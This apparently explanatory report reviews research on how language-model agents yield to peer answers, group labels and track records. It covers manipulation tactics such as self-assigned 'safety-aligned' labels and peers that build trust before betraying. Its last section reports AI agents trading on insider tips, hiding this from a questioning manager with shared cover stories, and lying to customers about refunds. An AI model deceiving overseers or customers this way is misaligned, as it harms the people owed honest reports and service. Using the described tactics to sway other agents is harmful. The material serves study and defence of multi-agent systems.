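When all the peers were wrong, models abandoned 63% of their right answers, 47 percentage points more than with the mixed panel, while when all the peers were right, models corrected 52% of their wrong answers, only 19 points more. Comparing the increases exaggerates the difference between the two effects, because the mixed panel already favoured the right answer by three votes to one, and the rates themselves are much closer. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably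 harder, and that a bare answer may not be enough to solve them.

Even equal rates would be dangerous for an agent that is usually right, because it has more right answers to lose. Suppose the agent with 80% accuracy revised at the average rates in the table whenever three peers agreed. Independent peers with 70% accuracy are right 93% of the time when all three agree, so the agent's accuracy in those cases would rise to about 86%. With copied peers, it would fall to about 72%. A calibrated agent that knew which kind of peers it had would reach 93% with independent peers and stay at 80% with copied ones. These figures are rough because the models saw six peers, not three.

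Some of the revisions had nothing to do with the peers' opinions, since the models still changed 25% of their answers when all six peers said they were unsure. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), as its title indicates, makes the stronger claim that most of the measured conformity is not social.

Peers also affected models that were already wrong. When all the peers chose the same wrong answer, 57% of the initially wrong answers changed to it, compared with 21% when the panel was mixed. This makes later agreement between the agents less informative. Qu and colleagues picked the wrong answers at random, but a manipulator could choose more carefully. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when they already found that answer plausible.

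Labels such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than agreement. Giving one peer in a mixed panel such a label raised the share of right answers overturned from 16% to 21% and slightly lowered the share of wrong answers repaired. In another test, raising the number of labelled peers from one to five made models 28 to 30 percentage points more likely to switch to those peers' answer, whether it was right or wrong. But the unlabelled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each extra label also switched one peer to the labelled peers' answer, and the increase can't be attributed to authority alone.

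Asking models to reason step by step reduced the share of right answers that unanimous wrong peers overturned from 64% to 37%, but also made the models less likely to accept corrections. Asking them to reconsider after seeing their peers' answers reduced that share to 41%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers that unanimous right peers corrected from 53% to 33%. Reconsidering makes the agent less likely to change its answer whether its peers are independent or copied. In the example above, its accuracy would be about 84% with independent peers and 75% with copied ones.

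### Who the peers appear to be

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, varied what models were told about their peers. They gave 12 open models nine kinds of task, each with seven peers that all chose the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then grouped the participants as AI assistants and humans, by model family, or into a meaningless "Group Blue" and "Group Green". In some trials, they added an ally who gave the right answer.

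| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

The colours carry no information about accuracy, yet they produced the largest drop. Models followed a wrong majority from the other colour only 4.2% of the time. The family labels are informative because peers from the same family are more likely to share one another's errors, so their agreement should count for less. The models tended to give it more weight instead. Ten of the 12 followed a majority from the same family more often than an unlabelled one, although the average increase was not statistically significant.

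A correct ally had opposite effects on people and on the models. In Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, participants judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. The models were more likely to follow their own group's error when they had a correct ally from the other group.

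Human majorities were an exception to the pattern. Models followed them 11.8% of the time, not clearly less often than they followed unlabelled peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) kept the answers the same while varying their supposed source, and according to its subtitle, human experts matter more to models than other language models do. Models can both prefer their own group and defer to human experts, because "human" and "expert" are different labels.

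Soffer and colleagues also described peers as "safety-aligned" or not. The models followed the peers described as safety-aligned 19.6% of the time and the others 6.2%, though both kinds were equally wrong. A manipulator that can write its own label therefore has an easy way to gain influence. When peers had no group labels, step-by-step reasoning halved conformity, to 6.7%. It also removed most of the group effects.

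*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for conforming to a group. Under *informational* influence, an agent treats others' answers as evidence, while under *normative* influence it goes along with them for social reasons. The paper studied six models and included tasks with no correct answer. Bayes' rule can determine how far an agent should change its view in response to evidence, but it doesn't justify a change made merely to fit in.

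### Filtering out harmful influence

*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows why it is hard to block the changes that make an answer worse while keeping those that improve it. A change is harmful exactly when the model's original answer was right, so a filter that could detect harmful changes could also determine whether that answer was right.

Hu therefore measured how well models' confidence and internal activity reveal whether their answers are right. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence could catch about 95% of harmful changes only by blocking most of the helpful ones. The reasons the models gave for changing their answers scored 0.46, no better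 than guessing.

Hu also altered the models' internal activity in the direction associated with being right. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but helpful and harmful revisions rose and fell together.

An agent can still benefit from imperfect knowledge of its own reliability. Suppose the agent with 80% accuracy can identify which half of its answers are 95% reliable and which half are 65% reliable. If it follows the copied peers only on the second half, its overall accuracy rises to 82.5%. Hu's argument applies only to filters that use the model's own signals. A filter that uses the peers' records, or evidence of whether they copied one another, has information that the model lacks.

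The problem is worse when agents revise one another's answers repeatedly. In groups of 6 to 24 agents, the final consensus was usually right if most agents started out right. If most started out wrong, the consensus on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was right at most 32% of the time. Adding agents didn't help, and groups of different models did worse than their best member. A correct minority lost to the majority in 71% to 100% of the cases Hu examined.

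### Learning whom to trust from a record

An agent can also judge peers by their past answers. In Song, Pala and colleagues' *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), models took part in simulated quiz contests called KAIROS, where they could see their peers' past answers. A peer counted as trusted if it had often agreed with the model, whether or not it was right. A peer could therefore earn trust by sharing the model's mistakes or repeating its opinions. Peers typically caused models to lose more right answers than they gained. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the best models more sensitive to peers.

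Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to train agents to use peers' records of accuracy. They first showed that ordinary training doesn't achieve this. They trained small models with one peer that was always right and one that was always wrong, then reversed the two roles for the test. A model that relied on the peers' records should have followed the wrong peer. But when the peers showed their reasoning, the reversal lowered one model's accuracy in mathematics only from 86% to 81%, so the model had mostly been judging the current answers. Its accuracy dropped to 49% when both peers were wrong, so it wasn't checking those answers well.

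Their method separates the two tasks:

1. The agent reads only the peers' answers to earlier questions and writes a profile of each peer, naming the most reliable.
2. It then receives these profiles with the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the earlier ones.

In training, the agent earns a reward for naming the right peer in the first step and another for answering correctly in the second. Keeping the new question out of the first step prevents the agent from choosing a peer because its latest answer sounds convincing. Zhou and colleagues trained two small models this way and had larger models follow the two steps without this training.

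The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when four peers gave answers without reasons. The "ordinary" peers were models of different strengths. In the deceptive panel, one peer was always right and the other three deliberately gave wrong answers.

| Model | Alone | Ordinary peers, no record | Ordinary peers, with profiles | Deceptive panel, no record | Deceptive panel, with profiles |
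|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 55% | 42.5% | 70% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 52.5% | 57.5% | 65% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5% | 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 92.5% | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 90% | 85% | 90% | 100% |

The test contained only 40 questions, so each is worth 2.5 points and many of the differences could be due to chance. The perfect score is also less impressive because one peer was always right and the agent only had to identify it. Even with such a peer available, the trained Qwen 3-8B scored no better than it did alone. The two Gemini models gained little from the ordinary panel. Its strongest peer was Gemini 3 Flash itself, and even a reliable peer is of little help if it can answer only the questions the learner already can.

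### A peer that is honest until it matters

A peer can build a good record in order to deceive later. If the agent starts out treating every level of accuracy as equally likely, it estimates the accuracy of a peer with n right answers out of n as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four right answers, the peer's next answer favours B by 5 to 1, which outweighs the 4 to 1 odds from the agent's own answer. Four honest answers to easy questions would therefore be enough to make the agent accept a lie about an important one. A spy in Avalon who lets the first mission succeed uses the same method.

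A longer record doesn't help an agent distinguish a peer that is always honest from one that is waiting to mislead it on an important question. Both give the same answers until that question arrives, so the likelihood ratio of their records is 1. Suppose 10% of peers with perfect records are waiting. That share is still 10% after a hundred more right answers. When one of these peers contradicts the agent on the important question, the probability that the peer is right is 69%. The agent should follow the peer if it has to choose immediately, but should check first if the loss from checking is less than 31% of the loss from a wrong answer.

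Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested this kind of betrayal on 11 models with BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 questions. Six peers gave right answers in the early rounds and then the same wrong answer in the last. Across the largest models from five families, the peers overturned an average of 31.3% of the model's right answers, compared with 23.5% when the peers had no track record. With a track record, the rate rose from 15% to 44% for Llama 3 but fell from 40% to 28% for Gemma 2.

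The reverse manipulation had a larger effect. When peers that had been wrong earlier gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47.2% of the right answers they would have given alone. They rejected these answers because of who seemed to recommend them. This can be reasonable, since agreement from a peer that is nearly always wrong can be evidence against an answer. But six peers that always give identical answers should count as only one source of evidence.

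Zhou and colleagues' method makes agents use records more, so it also makes betrayal more effective. In their test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the reliable peer turned bad. They acknowledge that a reliable peer may later fail or come under someone else's control, and leave changes in reliability to future work.

### Checking claims instead of counting votes

Qu and colleagues recommend treating peers' answers as claims to check against the question. If three agents say that a program returns 7, running the program shows whether they are right, regardless of whether they reached that answer independently, copied it or invented it. The learner in the shared bandit similarly tried a recommended arm before judging the adviser. Checking also protects against a misleading answer from a peer with a perfect record, because the result doesn't depend on who made the claim.

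Reading a peer's argument is not enough for an agent to judge whether the peer's answer is right. The small models in Zhou and colleagues' first test saw their peers' reasoning and still answered at most 49% of questions correctly when both peers were wrong. Qu and colleagues suggest finding specific evidence for and against each option, but they did not test this. Hu likewise proposes using an outside verifier or retrieved evidence before the agent revises its answer.

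If checking takes too many resources, a system can at least make the votes more informative. Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others, and verifying identities instead of accepting labels. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* describes methods that look for copying and give copied evidence less weight. Shared false answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones, because accurate sources often agree on the truth without copying. Hu found that unanimous wrong panels overturned about 2.2 times as many right answers as mixed panels, so a system should also avoid presenting several copies of one answer as a consensus.

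### Agents that mislead unprompted

Most of these experiments used scripted peers, so they don't show how often real agents would mislead anyone. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, placed seven open models in a simulated investment firm. The agents received an inside tip about a merger, with no instruction to use it or hide it. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs and teams of three in 68.2%. In 31.0% of all single-agent runs and 62.2% of all team runs, the agents traded on the tip, hid the reason in their report, and kept hiding it when a manager asked directly.

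Most of this increase came from the additional trades. Among runs with an insider trade, the deception persisted in about 88% of single-agent runs and 91% of team runs. Some teams also developed a shared cover story, so a manager who heard the same account from all three agents would have learned little more than from one. Fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty lowered the rate for teams from 62% to 30% of all runs.

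False statements can also come from ignorance, so *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checked that 18 models knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund. The models then acted as customer-service agents with a private business goal that favoured refusing it. On average, they lied in about a quarter of cases without being told to, and in 69% when instructed to. GPT-5.5 never lied in either setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of cases without instruction.

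The customer was another program, which started with low, medium or high trust in the agent. The table shows the averages for the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to.

| | Low initial trust | High initial trust |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the agent lied | About 38% | About 38% |
| Lies that the customer detected | 72% | 32% |
| Lies that succeeded | 18% | 58% |

Multiplying the first and last rows shows that low-trust customers were deceived in about 7% of cases and high-trust customers in about 22%. The agents never saw the customer's level of trust directly, which may be why they lied equally often in both cases. All the customers could look up the same records and policies, but the experimenters had programmed the low-trust ones to check claims more often, so these figures don't show how people would behave.
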